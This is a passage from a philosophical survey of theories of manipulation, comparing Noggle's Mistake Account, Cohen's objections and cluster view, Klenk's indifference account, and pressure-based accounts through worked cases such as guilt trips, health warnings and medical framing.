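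The condition about self-interest makes a difference in CLINIC. Suppose the adviser deliberately gives the patient too much hope, and the extra hope only benefits her, because it helps her endure an unpleasant treatment she wants anyway. Noggle would call this manipulation, though perhaps forgivable. Under Barnhill's definition, we would first have to decide whether too much hope is typically bad for people, or likely to be bad for this patient. FAMINE does not become manipulation just because giving money away is costly. If the listener's sadness is fitting, she has not fallen short of any ideal, so the question of self-interest does not arise.

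Barnhill's condition explains why people hesitate to call a kind exaggeration manipulative. Yet many people object to benevolent manipulation, and a patient who learned that her adviser had inflated her hopes might well feel manipulated even if she had benefited. Noggle's definition fits that reaction better, because under it the benefit to the patient bears only on whether the manipulation was justified.

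### The Mistake Account

Trickery accounts have trouble explaining why nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail count as manipulation. A teenager who nags for a new phone need not give the parent a false belief or an unfitting emotion. The parent may understand the situation and give in to get some peace. One could say that trickery and pressure are two kinds of manipulation, but then it would be puzzling that people use one word for both.

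In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) offered a solution that he later developed into the Mistake Account. He argued that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, against their own judgement of what is best. Suppose an influencer offers the target a reward for doing X or threatens a penalty for refusing. If the reward is big enough to make X the best option, the target has accepted a good offer. If the penalty is so severe that X becomes the least bad option, the influencer has coerced the target. The remaining rewards and penalties are too small to make X the better choice, so Noggle argued that a target who gives in to one of them has chosen the lesser good.

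People make this mistake partly because of timing. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) counts the tendency to choose a lesser good now over a greater good later among the manipulator's levers. The parent gets peace and quiet immediately but will pay for the phone for months. The recovering alcoholic whose rival kept offering him drinks is an even clearer example, since he knew how a relapse would harm him.

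The book defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Trickery produces a faulty state, such as a false belief or excessive guilt, and pressure produces a faulty choice. An early form of this view appeared in 1996, when Noggle classed temptation as manipulation because it gives people desires that conflict with their own judgement. He later added the claim that all manipulative pressure works in a similar way.

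Emotional appeals can therefore involve two kinds of mistake. Suppose Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about something harmless. If she concludes that she ought not to do it, her mistake is the guilt. If she sees that the guilt is unwarranted but gives in because she can't bear the feeling, her mistake is acting against her own judgement. A theory that considered only whether emotions fit the situation would not account for the second mistake.

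Noggle's moral view follows from the definition. Making a mistake is bad, so getting someone to make one is presumptively wrong, although extreme situations can justify it. The worst manipulation also damages people's well-being or autonomy.

### Cohen's objections

Shlomo Cohen offers the most detailed criticism of Noggle's theory, though he calls it perhaps the most compelling view in the literature. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) argues that inducing a mistake is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

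In one of his examples, Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne wants her to choose D. Daphne gives her sensible arguments for choosing B, then for moving to C, and finally for D. Gabby reasons well at every step and ends up with an option she never minded, yet Daphne has used her as a pawn throughout. A defender of Noggle could reply that Gabby lacked a relevant fact, because she might have listened differently had she known that Daphne stood to gain. That reply has some force, but if not knowing about an adviser's interest always counted as a mistake, much ordinary advice would be manipulative.

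In another example, which involves emotion more directly, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, is in no hurry, and wants to set an example for his children. He would also be embarrassed to eat costly chocolates in front of a poor man. He gives, acting on his own values. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him without leading him astray. But one could also see the beggar as choosing a moment when the contrast between luxury and need is hard to ignore. If the father's embarrassment is fitting, the case looks rather like FAMINE, and people who accept Noggle's verdict there may want to accept it here.

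Cohen's point about guilt is harder to answer. Noggle wrote that it does not seem manipulative to make people feel guilty about something clearly immoral. Cohen agrees that it usually isn't, but observes that one can "rub it in" manipulatively even when the guilt is deserved. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, for what, in what words and for how long. In the version of GUILT where Y is seriously wrong, Irving might break all of these norms and still leave Tonya feeling no guiltier than she should. Noggle could reply with a point he made in 1996, that people who offer counsel may be pushy or cruel without being manipulative. Whether that is enough depends on whether one takes "manipulative" to describe what Irving does to Tonya's feelings or how he treats her.

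Cohen also gives a case of the opposite kind. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer a slightly mistaken impression, but even Noggle hesitates to call it manipulation. Cohen infers that the standard for manipulation must be what people conventionally accept, not an ideal. Conventions about emotion are especially vague. When someone begs a partner to give the relationship another chance, no rule fixes how much hope or pity is too much. Noggle might answer that interviewers expect candidates to dress up and allow for it, so they make no mistake. This reply seems right about interviews, but it does not help with the case of the partner.

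Cohen also denies that giving in to manipulative pressure is always weakness of will. He borrows a case from Barnhill in which one parent wants to go camping and the other does not. While they are discussing it, the first parent asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. The reluctant parent has not acted against their own judgement, but the tactic looks like a clear case of manipulation by pressure.

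In 1996 Noggle suggested calling such tactics "maneuvering", because they change the target's circumstances, not their psychology. He could say the same about the camping trip. But that would defeat much of the purpose of the Mistake Account, which was to bring trickery and pressure under one definition, because much pressure works by changing what the target stands to lose.

Another of Cohen's examples seems less damaging to the Mistake Account. You are wavering between two options, though one is plainly better by your own standards and you will eventually choose it. A friend who is afraid you will miss your chance rushes and prods you until, anxious and irritated, you shout that you'll take it. Cohen says this is manipulation without a mistake, because you chose correctly. But the Mistake Account also covers mistakes made while deciding. If your friend made you more anxious than the situation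 warranted, your friend influenced you through a faulty emotion, even though your choice was sound. Cohen's example succeeds only if your anxiety was in proportion to the risk of losing the opportunity, and then it is less obvious that your friend manipulated you.

Finally, Cohen questions whether it is always a mistake to give in to pressure that does not justify giving in. People who live together need to be somewhat swayable. They may rightly doubt their own judgement, or trust that someone else has seen something but cannot explain it at the moment. Noggle can accept this and say that people who yield for such reasons are not akratic. But then it is hard to tell from someone's behaviour whether they yielded out of weakness or a sensible readiness to go along with others.

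Cohen and Noggle have continued the argument in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. *Manipulation* (De Marco and Davies 2026) introduces their debate, in which each philosopher presents his own view and answers the other's. Cohen's answer is *On Noggle's "Mistake Account"*. The two also disagree about whether manipulation is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws on Cohen's *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026) for the claim that manipulation is a "social lubricant", too important to human relations to be bad at its core. One of his examples is using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that people can get along.

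In Noggle's theory, the reassurance in that example is counsel if the insecurities are exaggerated, because calming them brings the person's feelings closer to what the situation warrants. Cohen and Noggle could therefore agree that the reassurance is harmless and disagree only about whether to call it manipulation. If the insecurities were justified, they would disagree about more than the word, because soothing the insecurities would induce a mistake. Noggle would want a justification for that, even if the resulting conversation were pleasant.

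## The view that manipulators do not care whether they reveal reasons

On a trickery account, manipulators try to lead people into mistakes. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks many manipulators have no such aim. They want a vote, a sale or a cancelled trip, and they use whatever will get it. Their targets often, but not always, make mistakes as a result. In Klenk's view, these people are manipulators because they do not choose their methods in order to show anyone a reason.

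Klenk has worded this idea in several ways. The differences look small, but they affect who counts as a manipulator.

### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk argued against the hidden influence account and proposed that manipulation is "careless influence". In his view, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. She would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons, although she need not consciously think this.

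On this definition, a person can manipulate people into doing what he or she knows they have good reason to do. Klenk mentions parents who use whatever is most likely to make a small child do something instead of explaining why the child should do it. These parents do not care whether their method reveals the child's reasons, even though they may care a great deal about those reasons.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls manipulation "negligent" influence. On his account, an influencer manipulates if she fails to meet either of two conditions. She meets Negligence I if she would have chosen a different method had this one not revealed reasons to the target. She meets Negligence II if her chosen method would in fact reveal reasons to the target.

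Klenk added Negligence II because of Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*. Suppose the only way to influence Spock is to send him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. Klenk says that with Negligence I alone, nobody could manipulate Spock. That seems wrong, because someone could surely send him sound proofs for bad purposes. But Negligence II does not seem to help, because any proof the influencer sends will reveal reasons to Spock, so the influencer satisfies both conditionals.

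By 2023 Klenk preferred the word "indifferent" to "careless". Klenk (2023) explains in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that "careless" misleadingly suggested that manipulators are lazy or do not plan, when many plan meticulously. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) now describes manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain why the manipulator chose those means.

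The words "aimed at a goal" exclude accidents. Klenk counts the function of a design as an aim, so the definition can also apply to software. The rest of the definition concerns why someone chose a particular means, which may differ from why they decided to speak at all. Suppose a company decides, for good moral reasons, to tell customers how its algorithm works, and has to choose between a text and a video. It isn't manipulating them if it chooses the video because people learn more from videos, but it is if it chooses the video to win favour, even though it had good reasons for informing them.

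On the reading Klenk adopts in 2023, only the influencer's motives determine whether something is manipulation. Harm to a vulnerable target can make manipulation worse, but it cannot turn an honest attempt to reveal reasons into manipulation.

### What it takes to reveal a reason

The formula depends heavily on what "revealing reasons" means. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act, think or feel in ways that reasons support, and to do so because they recognise those reasons. Doing the right thing by luck or for the wrong reason is not enough.

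The method need not be an argument, since Klenk also mentions pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion, and points out that many ways of responding to reasons involve feeling. If someone reaches for a poisonous mushroom, a friend's look of horror may reveal the danger sooner than a sentence about toxins would. Klenk's account therefore avoids the bypassing account's problem of classing every emotional appeal as a non-rational influence.

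Klenk also disagrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that people often have good reason to feel or do something without reflecting. The friend's look of horror, for example, would be less useful if it invited deliberation.

The definition of "reason-revealing" may be too broad. A cup of coffee can make a tired juror more likely to follow the evidence, but it would be strange to say that coffee reveals reasons. Presumably the method must draw attention to some particular reason, which the definition does not require. The definition also does not specify what the method must be "more likely" than. A frightening picture may make a smoker more responsive to the dangers of smoking than silence would, but less responsive than a calm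 conversation would. Klenk acknowledges that the notion needs more work.

### Justified anger and sound arguments

If manipulators care only whether a reason works, as Mills held, they will sometimes give good reasons, because good reasons sometimes work best. Gorin drew this conclusion before Klenk did. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he tries to gain your trust by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and by criticising other people for lying. He then has to leave the country for good before he can tell the lie. Gorin finds it plausible that the man was manipulating you throughout, although his advice was good and you had good reason to trust him.

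Klenk uses the same idea against the trickery account. He describes two cases of what he calls hijacking, in which a manipulator exploits a mental capacity that is working properly.

Klenk thinks the politicians in two cases manipulate people, but that neither tries to give them a faulty belief or emotion. In the first case, a politician who thinks voters are irrational makes sexist comments to provoke the opposition. The opposition responds angrily, which puts off his base and some undecided voters, and he benefits. Anger is a reasonable reaction to sexist comments. In the second case, a politician discovers that voters care about the environment. She gives good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she does not care about it at all. It is reasonable for voters to accept good arguments for a true conclusion.

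The case of the environmental arguments is the less convincing of the two. Klenk considers the reply that the voters violate a norm against acting on disingenuous influence. He answers that this would make the trickery account circular, because manipulation would then mean getting people to violate a norm against being manipulated. But defenders of the trickery account can say that the voters falsely believe the politician cares about the environment. This belief is relevant, since a politician who doesn't care may drop the policy once in office. Suppose instead that she admits she doesn't care about the environment but promises to protect it anyway, and means it. Then she deceives nobody, but it is no longer clear that she manipulates anybody.

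The case of the sexist comments is harder for Noggle to answer. He could argue that the opponents make a mistake in how they act on their anger, since their protests help the man they are protesting against. But they may know this and still believe that someone has to object. They would then be making no obvious mistake, yet many people would still say that the man had manipulated them.

Klenk's conditionals have trouble with his own example of the environmental politician. Suppose the voters respond only to good arguments. If her arguments had not revealed reasons, they would not have worked, and she would have chosen something else, so she satisfies Negligence I. She also satisfies Negligence II, because her arguments do reveal reasons. Taken literally, the conditionals imply that she does not manipulate anyone.

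The current formula avoids this result because it is about why the environmental politician chose her arguments. She chose them to win votes, and would have been just as happy with an empty slogan that worked equally well. But Klenk had hoped that conditionals would make manipulation easier to detect and even to measure. In 2024 he suggested comparing the method someone chose with the one they would have chosen if they had aimed to reveal reasons. This test would not identify the politician as a manipulator either, because an honest campaigner might have given the same arguments, so one has to know her motives.

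### Manipulation and bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar tries to communicate something false, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to bullshit rather than to lying. A manipulator may happen to give someone a good reason, just as a bullshitter may happen to say something true. Each is at fault for not caring whether he does.

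Klenk differs from Noggle, whose manipulator is more like a liar. Klenk's manipulator may have no view about what the target ought to believe or feel. For example, a fundraiser can choose a sad photograph because it brings in money, without ever wondering how sad it ought to make people.

Some manipulators do care whether they reveal reasons, because their plans depend on hiding them. Klenk describes Iago as clever and scheming but utterly negligent about Othello's reasons, since all he wants is for his plan to succeed. But if Othello recognised the reasons he really has, he would trust his wife, Desdemona, and the plan would fail, so Iago has to keep him from recognising them. This makes Iago more like a liar than a bullshitter. The formula still covers him, because someone who tries to hide reasons is not choosing his methods in order to reveal them, but "indifference" is a poor name for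 what he does.

Klenk similarly says that hardly any fraudsters deceive people for its own sake; they want the money. That is true, but they may still intend to deceive, because the false belief is how they get the money, and people normally intend the means they use as well as the end. Klenk's point is more persuasive about a cafeteria manager who places healthy food where students are most likely to take it. The manager wants the students to eat well, and if they choose without thinking about nutrition, that may be only a side effect.

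Comparing manipulation with bullshit also raises the question of whether manipulation depends on the setting. Don Fallis, who writes on lying, argues that deception is possible only where people expect truthful assertion. Klenk doubts that manipulation requires a similar expectation. Lovers and bantering friends often do not expect each other to reveal reasons, but he thinks they can still manipulate each other. In his view, the setting affects whether the manipulation is wrong.

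### Two versions of each case

If Klenk is right, what the influencer says does not by itself make any of the six cases manipulative or innocent. In each case, an influencer could choose the same appeal either because it reveals a reason or only because it works.

In FAMINE, a speaker may describe the children in vivid detail because a bare statistic would not make the listener grasp how they live. Another speaker may use the same details because those details have raised the most money in the past. Klenk would call only the second speaker a manipulator, even if both listeners end up exactly as sad as the suffering warrants. Noggle would call neither speaker a manipulator if both were trying to make the listener as sad as they thought appropriate.

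Similarly, the campaigners in WARNING are manipulating smokers if they choose the picture merely because it reduced smoking in a trial, but not if they choose it to make smokers appreciate a danger they know about but rarely think about. This result is awkward for public health campaigners, who have good reason to test what works. They could reply that they took the drop in smoking as evidence that the picture had made people appreciate the danger. Whether that is true depends on whether they would have been satisfied with a picture that worked in another way, such as by making the packet embarrassing to carry.

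GUILT has two versions. If Y is seriously wrong, Irving may want Tonya to see whom it would hurt, or he may simply know that she gives in when she feels guilty. If Y is harmless, he cannot reveal that it is wrong, but he can sincerely try to if he mistakenly believes it is. In that case, he is not manipulating her, although her guilt is unwarranted.

In LAYOFF, Jack manipulates Jill, because he mentions her job only to make her anxious enough to give in. But suppose visiting Jill's family would require expensive flights. Jack might then mention the possible lay-off because it is a reason to save money. He could use the same words and make Jill just as anxious without manipulating her.

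If the listener in CLINIC has stopped believing that recovery is possible, the adviser may dwell on the one patient who recovered to try to reveal a reason for some hope. But if the adviser does it just to cheer her up, or to get her to sign the consent form, it is manipulation, whether or not her hope is excessive and whether or not she benefits. Noggle would care whether her hope is excessive, and Barnhill would care about that and whether she benefits.

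In SURGERY, the surgeon may say "90% survive" to restore a frightened patient's sense of proportion, or because more patients agree when they hear it. In the second case, the surgeon manipulates the patient even though the operation is best for her. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, makes the general point that people can pursue good ends, such as healthier behaviour or better learning, by manipulative means.

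A surgeon might also say "90% survive" out of habit, or because the hospital's leaflet puts it that way. This surgeon mentions a figure in order to reveal the odds, but that aim does not explain why the surgeon says "survive" rather than "die". Klenk does not say how finely to divide a message into separate means of influence, so it is unclear whether we should ask about the figure or the word. Klenk's example of the company choosing between text and video suggests that such details matter. But every message has details that the speaker did not choose in order to reveal reasons, and if any one of them were enough for manipulation, nearly all persuasion would be partly manipulative.

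### Self-interest and mixed motives

Someone can give only sound reasons and still act purely out of self-interest. Klenk discusses a marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine. He thinks she can avoid manipulating the people who read it even if she does not care about them. He therefore rejects the idea that influencers must care whether the change they want is reasonable for the target, since that would make all influence manipulative unless it was altruistic or mutually beneficial. Influencers may pursue their own interests, as long as they try to do so by showing people the reasons they have.

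But we cannot tell from the poster alone whether the marketer is a manipulator. She is like the environmental politician if she would gladly have replaced the facts with a photograph of a happy family to sell more medicine. Klenk accepts this implication. He says that a trickster who discovered that voters were rational and fully informed would switch to good arguments but would still be manipulating them.

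On this view, two companies could print identical posters and only one of them would be manipulating its customers. It is not obvious what that company's customers could complain about, as they learned the truth and responded to it sensibly. They might say they were lucky, since the company told them the truth only because it happened to sell. That is a good reason to distrust the company in future, but it is less clear that this poster manipulated them.

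Most people who try to influence others have more than one motive. Suppose a health campaign starts with ten pictures, rejects seven because they exaggerate the damage that smoking does, then tests the other three and uses the one that persuades the most people to quit. The campaign shortlisted that picture because it aimed to reveal reasons, and chose it from the shortlist because it was the most effective. Another campaign might first find the three most effective pictures and then, since they work equally well, use the most accurate one. Accuracy and effectiveness both affected each campaign's choice.

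Klenk (2024) writes that the criterion of revealing reasons must play a "decisive role" in the choice. This could mean that the influencer would reject any method that did not reveal reasons. The campaign that began by removing exaggerated pictures would then meet the criterion, but the one that began with effectiveness would not, because it would have used an exaggerated picture if that had worked better. "Decisive" could also mean settling the final choice, which would reverse both verdicts. The first reading is more plausible because it lets honest people care about results. Klenk does not choose between the two readings. He also treats manipulation as a yes-or-no matter and has no account of partial motives, although motives come in degrees.

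### Sincere people who reveal nothing

A campaigner might sincerely believe that a picture of a diseased lung will help smokers appreciate a danger they already know about, when it only disgusts them and makes them look away. Read literally, Negligence II makes her a manipulator because her method revealed no reasons. This seems unfair to someone who tried to communicate and failed.

Klenk's other versions do not have this problem. The campaigner did not disregard whether the picture would reveal reasons, and she chose it in order to reveal them. In 2023 Klenk says explicitly that a failed attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative, whereas an attempt to do something else that happens to reveal reasons is manipulation. He compares the second case to deception, since a deceiver can accidentally make someone believe the truth. But we would normally say that such a person had tried to deceive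 and failed. So the comparison better supports calling the influencer's act manipulative than calling the target a victim of manipulation. Klenk has a separate theory of what it is to be a victim, on which an injustice must explain the victim's behaviour.

Because the current formula excuses sincere people, it also excuses some who seem manipulative. If a cult recruiter uses sleepless nights and constant affection because he sincerely believes they help newcomers see the truth, the formula implies that he is not manipulating anyone. The same problem affects Mike's guilt trip over Janice's visit to New York. In Barnhill's version, Mike believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. He may have repeated himself all weekend because he thought she had not understood how much the trip would hurt her parents, in which case he was trying to reveal a reason. Klenk presents Mike as a clear case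 of manipulation, so Klenk must assume that Mike would have said anything that kept her at home.

One solution would be to take the word "negligent" more literally. A negligent driver may wish nobody any harm and still be at fault for not checking the mirror. Similarly, a sincere influencer might count as a manipulator if he did not try to find out whether his methods revealed reasons. The recruiter would then be a manipulator, and the campaigner would not be if she had taken reasonable care. However, Klenk uses "negligence" as a technical term and has not developed the account in this direction. This change would also make manipulation depend on more than the influencer's motives.

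### Comfort, jokes and shouted requests

The most common worry about Klenk's account is that it counts too many kinds of influence as manipulation. People influence one another all the time without intending to reveal reasons, as when they hug a crying friend, tell a joke to lighten the mood, or shout "Hold the door!" as they run for a lift.

Klenk uses the shout as an example of influence aimed at a goal, but he does not say whether it is manipulation. He could argue that it isn't, because a request gives people a reason they did not have before, and shouting is a sensible way to tell a stranger that someone wants the door held. But suppose the person running for the lift is not thinking about reasons, and shouts because people tend to obey a shout. Then the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice to shout, and the formula classifies an ordinary request as manipulation.

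Jokes are easier to defend, at least when the aim is to amuse. If something is funny, that is a reason to be amused by it, and telling the joke well reveals how funny it is. A salesperson who tells the same joke to make a customer less careful with money has a different aim. Comfort is harder to defend. A hug can show a grieving friend that they are not alone, which is a reason to feel less desolate, and it can help someone who is panicking to think clearly again and so respond better to reasons. But people often hug a friend simply to make the pain stop, without trying to reveal anything, and few of us would call this manipulation.

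Klenk's reply to an objection about trade also applies to such cases. Sellers usually don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons, so his account implies that a great many economic exchanges are manipulative. Klenk accepts this but denies that it is a problem, because he does not think manipulation is bad by definition. He could say the same about the hug.

This reply is consistent, but it makes "manipulation" a less critical term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a morally neutral definition may suit some scientific purposes, but that people who call an influence manipulative are usually criticising it.

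Klenk accepts the breadth of his account partly because he wants a single criterion. In a post for Cardiff University, *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), he criticises theories that count an influence as manipulation if it has some features from a list, such as hidden influence, harm and loss of autonomy. He argues that these theories leave it unclear what the different kinds of manipulation have in common. They may also lead to conflicting advice, since making an influence less hidden could make it more harmful. But a single criterion is useful only if it picks out the right cases, and Klenk admits that his could classify too many AI systems as manipulative. He calls avoiding this a key challenge.

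Klenk explains when manipulation is wrong by appealing to norms about when people ought to persuade one another. Parents may manipulate a toddler, for instance, but should increasingly give reasons as the child grows up. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he says lovers may manipulate each other legitimately and "without moral residue", which suggests that some manipulation is not wrong in any respect. But in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he says that even flirting or sulking involves some injustice, however small, when it leads to manipulated behaviour. If so, the hug would also wrong the friend slightly whenever the person giving it wanted only to stop the pain.

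## Guilt trips as pressure, and views without a single definition

The hidden influence account has trouble explaining guilt trips, sulking and emotional blackmail because they are often open. Trickery accounts have trouble because these tactics need not create a false belief or an unfitting emotion. A sulker can make the evening unpleasant and wait for the other person to give in, which is why Noggle had to bring in weakness of will.

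Sometimes the influencer does not mean to cause guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. It is plausible that Joan is manipulating them into feeling guilty without consciously intending to. If they have neglected her, they may be right to feel guilty. Anyone who holds that manipulators try to lead people into mistakes must either deny that Joan is a manipulator or say that she has an aim she is unaware of.

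### Pressure short of coercion

Sulking, nagging and emotional blackmail all make it unpleasant to refuse, and according to the pressure account, this is what makes them manipulative. On this view, rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts so much that the target cannot reasonably refuse, and manipulation lies in between.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this view in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their example of manipulation, a doctor wants a patient to take a medically necessary drug and makes it clear that he will be upset if she doesn't. The patient feels intimidated and agrees. She is still not convinced that the drug is the best option, but agreeing seems likely to improve her relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

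Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) added a condition about the influencer's purpose. In their view, influence becomes manipulative when the influencer no longer aims mainly to convince someone, in good faith, that an action fits that person's own assessment of the outcomes, and instead engineers agreement by putting pressure on "the manipulable features" of the person's motivation. Influence becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

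Most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, which is sensible, because a surgeon who says "90% survive" puts no pressure on anyone. The campaign in WARNING also applies no pressure, since it shows smokers the harm smoking does to them but adds no penalty of its own. It might count as pressure if the picture were on every packet, because smokers who hated looking at it would then face something slightly unpleasant with each cigarette.

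GUILT is harder for the pressure account to handle. Guilt is unpleasant whether or not Y is wrong, so Irving pressures Tonya in both versions. Yet if Y is seriously wrong, he may only be making her face that fact. Kligman and Culver could reply that he is acting in good faith in that case, but then good faith, not pressure, distinguishes the two versions.

### Threats, fines and hurt feelings

A parking fine gives drivers a reason not to park somewhere, and few people would call it manipulation. If the prospect of losing money is a reason, then a miserable evening with Irving seems to be one too, even though it has no bearing on the merits of Y. Similarly, the doctor's displeasure gives the patient a reason to say yes, but no reason to think that the drug will help her. The example is troubling because a patient's consent ought to reflect what she thinks of the treatment.

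Sulking is more like a fine than guilt is. A driver who thinks a parking rule is silly still has to pay the fine, but if Tonya is sure that Y is harmless, she has no guilt to fear unless the feeling persists despite her belief. So when Y is harmless, Irving can usually make her fear guilt over doing Y only by getting her to see it as wrong. The trickery account explains this better than the pressure account does.

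It also matters whether the influencer could prevent the harm. Mike told Janice that her parents would be sick with fear if she went to New York. If they cannot help being afraid, their fear is a consequence of the trip, and she has some reason to consider it, even if Mike goes on about it for too long. But a sulker who could cheer up whenever he liked is making a threat. Cohen points out that "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" may remind a partner of what they would lose by refusing, put pressure on them, or intimidate them, depending on how the two people judge each other's intentions, seriousness and vulnerability.

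Klenk gives a more extreme example. Mark is a terrible cook who takes rejection badly. At lunch he tells his wife, Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." Klenk considers this a paradigm of manipulation, but not trickery, because Mark is not trying to make Carola's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of any ideal. If Mark means what he says, Klenk seems right that this isn't trickery. Carola is right to believe him and be alarmed, and eating a bad lunch is clearly better than letting him hurt himself.

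But if Mark means what he says, he has given Carola a reason to eat the food, and a much stronger one than a fine. This is a problem for Klenk, who says that coercers, unlike manipulators, depend on their victims having good reasons to comply, because Mark depends on that too. He also seems to be a coercer by Kligman and Culver's test, since one could hardly expect Carola to refuse. If he is bluffing, he is trying to give her a false belief, and the trickery account applies after all. Perhaps the example seems so clearly manipulative because Carola normally wouldn't know whether he meant it, and would eat the food to avoid the risk.

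Claudia Mills used the word "manipulation" only for certain ways of changing how a choice looks to the person making it, as opposed to changing the options themselves. On her view, a threat to end a friendship would not be manipulation, because it removes the option of doing what the friend opposes and keeping the friend. The encyclopedia entry counters that emotional blackmail seems to tamper with a person's psychology at least as directly as Iago did when he dropped a handkerchief where it would make Othello suspicious. The fact that emotional blackmail works only on people who care about the blackmailer is not enough to show that it is manipulative, since a fine also works only on people who care about money. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. This excludes ordinary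 fines, but it would count sulking as manipulative only if the sulker regards the target's affection as a weakness, and not every sulker does.

### The amount and kind of pressure

Cohen doubts that manipulation and coercion differ in how much pressure they exert. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you give him your shoes. Now suppose instead that a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat, yet most people would call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

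A defender of the scale could answer that it measures only threats, and that the rich man is making an offer, but this does not help with another of Cohen's comparisons. Withdrawing encouragement from someone can exert as much psychological pressure as withdrawing welfare support, or more, yet the first is more likely to seem manipulative and the second coercive. The kind of loss evidently matters as well as its size. However hard emotional blackmailers press, we may call them manipulators partly because they use affection, approval and guilt.

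### Greenspan's hybrid and Baron's vice

Greenspan (2003) suggested that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting fully into either. This describes many guilt trips well. Irving may exaggerate how much Y would hurt him, which is deceptive, and also make Tonya dread his reaction, which is pressure. The campaign in WARNING neither threatens nor misleads smokers, so on Greenspan's view it would not manipulate them. But if manipulation always needs both elements, someone who sulks honestly is not a manipulator, and neither is someone who misdirects another person without pressure.

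Greenspan also suggested that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. This seems right about the doctor who says he will be upset if a patient does not take her medicine, because he is using a relationship that exists for a different purpose. A husband who says the same thing to his wife may be within his rights, because spouses expect to matter to each other in that way.

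Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, a departure from a sensible mean. Manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, or do it in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. At the opposite extreme are people who withhold helpful advice or let a drunken guest drive home. In Baron's view, manipulators need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it, and they may be unaware of this aim. Her view can therefore explain Joan's presents.

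It also explains why the guilt being deserved does not settle whether GUILT is manipulative. If Y is seriously wrong, saying nothing to Tonya might be a failure of friendship, and telling her plainly might be right. Bringing it up at every meal for a week could still be manipulative. Similarly, a health authority could do too little to warn smokers as well as too much. But people can try too hard to influence others without manipulating them, as when they coerce someone or keep pestering them with sound arguments after being asked to stop. Baron tells us what sort of fault manipulativeness is, but we need something more to distinguish it from coercion and pestering.

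### Manipulation as a cluster concept

Perhaps no definition will fit all the cases. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this idea by treating manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. He lists ten criteria, including the kind and strength of the influencer's intention, and whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, or bypasses or subverts rational control. Others are how hidden the influence is, how it affects the target, and whether the influencer acts for his own sake or makes the target a pawn in a grand plan. The last is how far the influence goes beyond what people would expect in the circumstances. The more criteria an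 influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, uses a metaphor to connect the cluster. Cohen argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are usually too mixed together for us to identify manipulation by looking for influence without argument. Instead, as the features of an influence gradually change, we reach a point where we begin to see the influencer as operating the other person like a machine. Cohen calls this "mechanification", which resembles Noggle's image of psychological levers.

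If Y is harmless, GUILT meets many of the criteria. Irving gets into Tonya's head, exploits her conscience and acts for his own sake, and she ends up feeling worse than she should. The influence may be completely open, but openness is only one of ten considerations. If Y is seriously wrong and Irving speaks up for the sake of the people it would hurt, the case is less typical of manipulation, though it becomes more typical if he keeps rubbing it in. WARNING is less typical still, because the campaign is open, aims to benefit the smoker and does what people expect of health campaigns. But it exploits fear, so it has something in common with manipulation.

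Cohen thinks manipulation is not typically bad, and seems so only because we think of extreme examples. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he denies that treating someone as a mechanism must be disrespectful, and argues that manipulation is often essential to politeness and to protecting people's privacy. For instance, someone who steers a conversation away from a guest's divorce may be managing everyone at the table out of respect for the guest. This is plausible, but many people would call such steering tact, and would call it manipulation only if they objected to it.

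### Changing how people feel

Fischer (2022), in *Then again, what is manipulation?*, defines manipulation so broadly that the definition leaves all the moral questions open. He compares manipulation to rhetoric as Aristotle understood it, a neutral tool that good and bad people can use for good and bad ends. He holds that manipulating people means intentionally changing their feelings, emotions or moods by presenting something as pleasant or unpleasant, while leaving them at least minimally free to choose. Deception, secrecy, selfishness and harm may make manipulation more effective or more objectionable, but it requires none of them.

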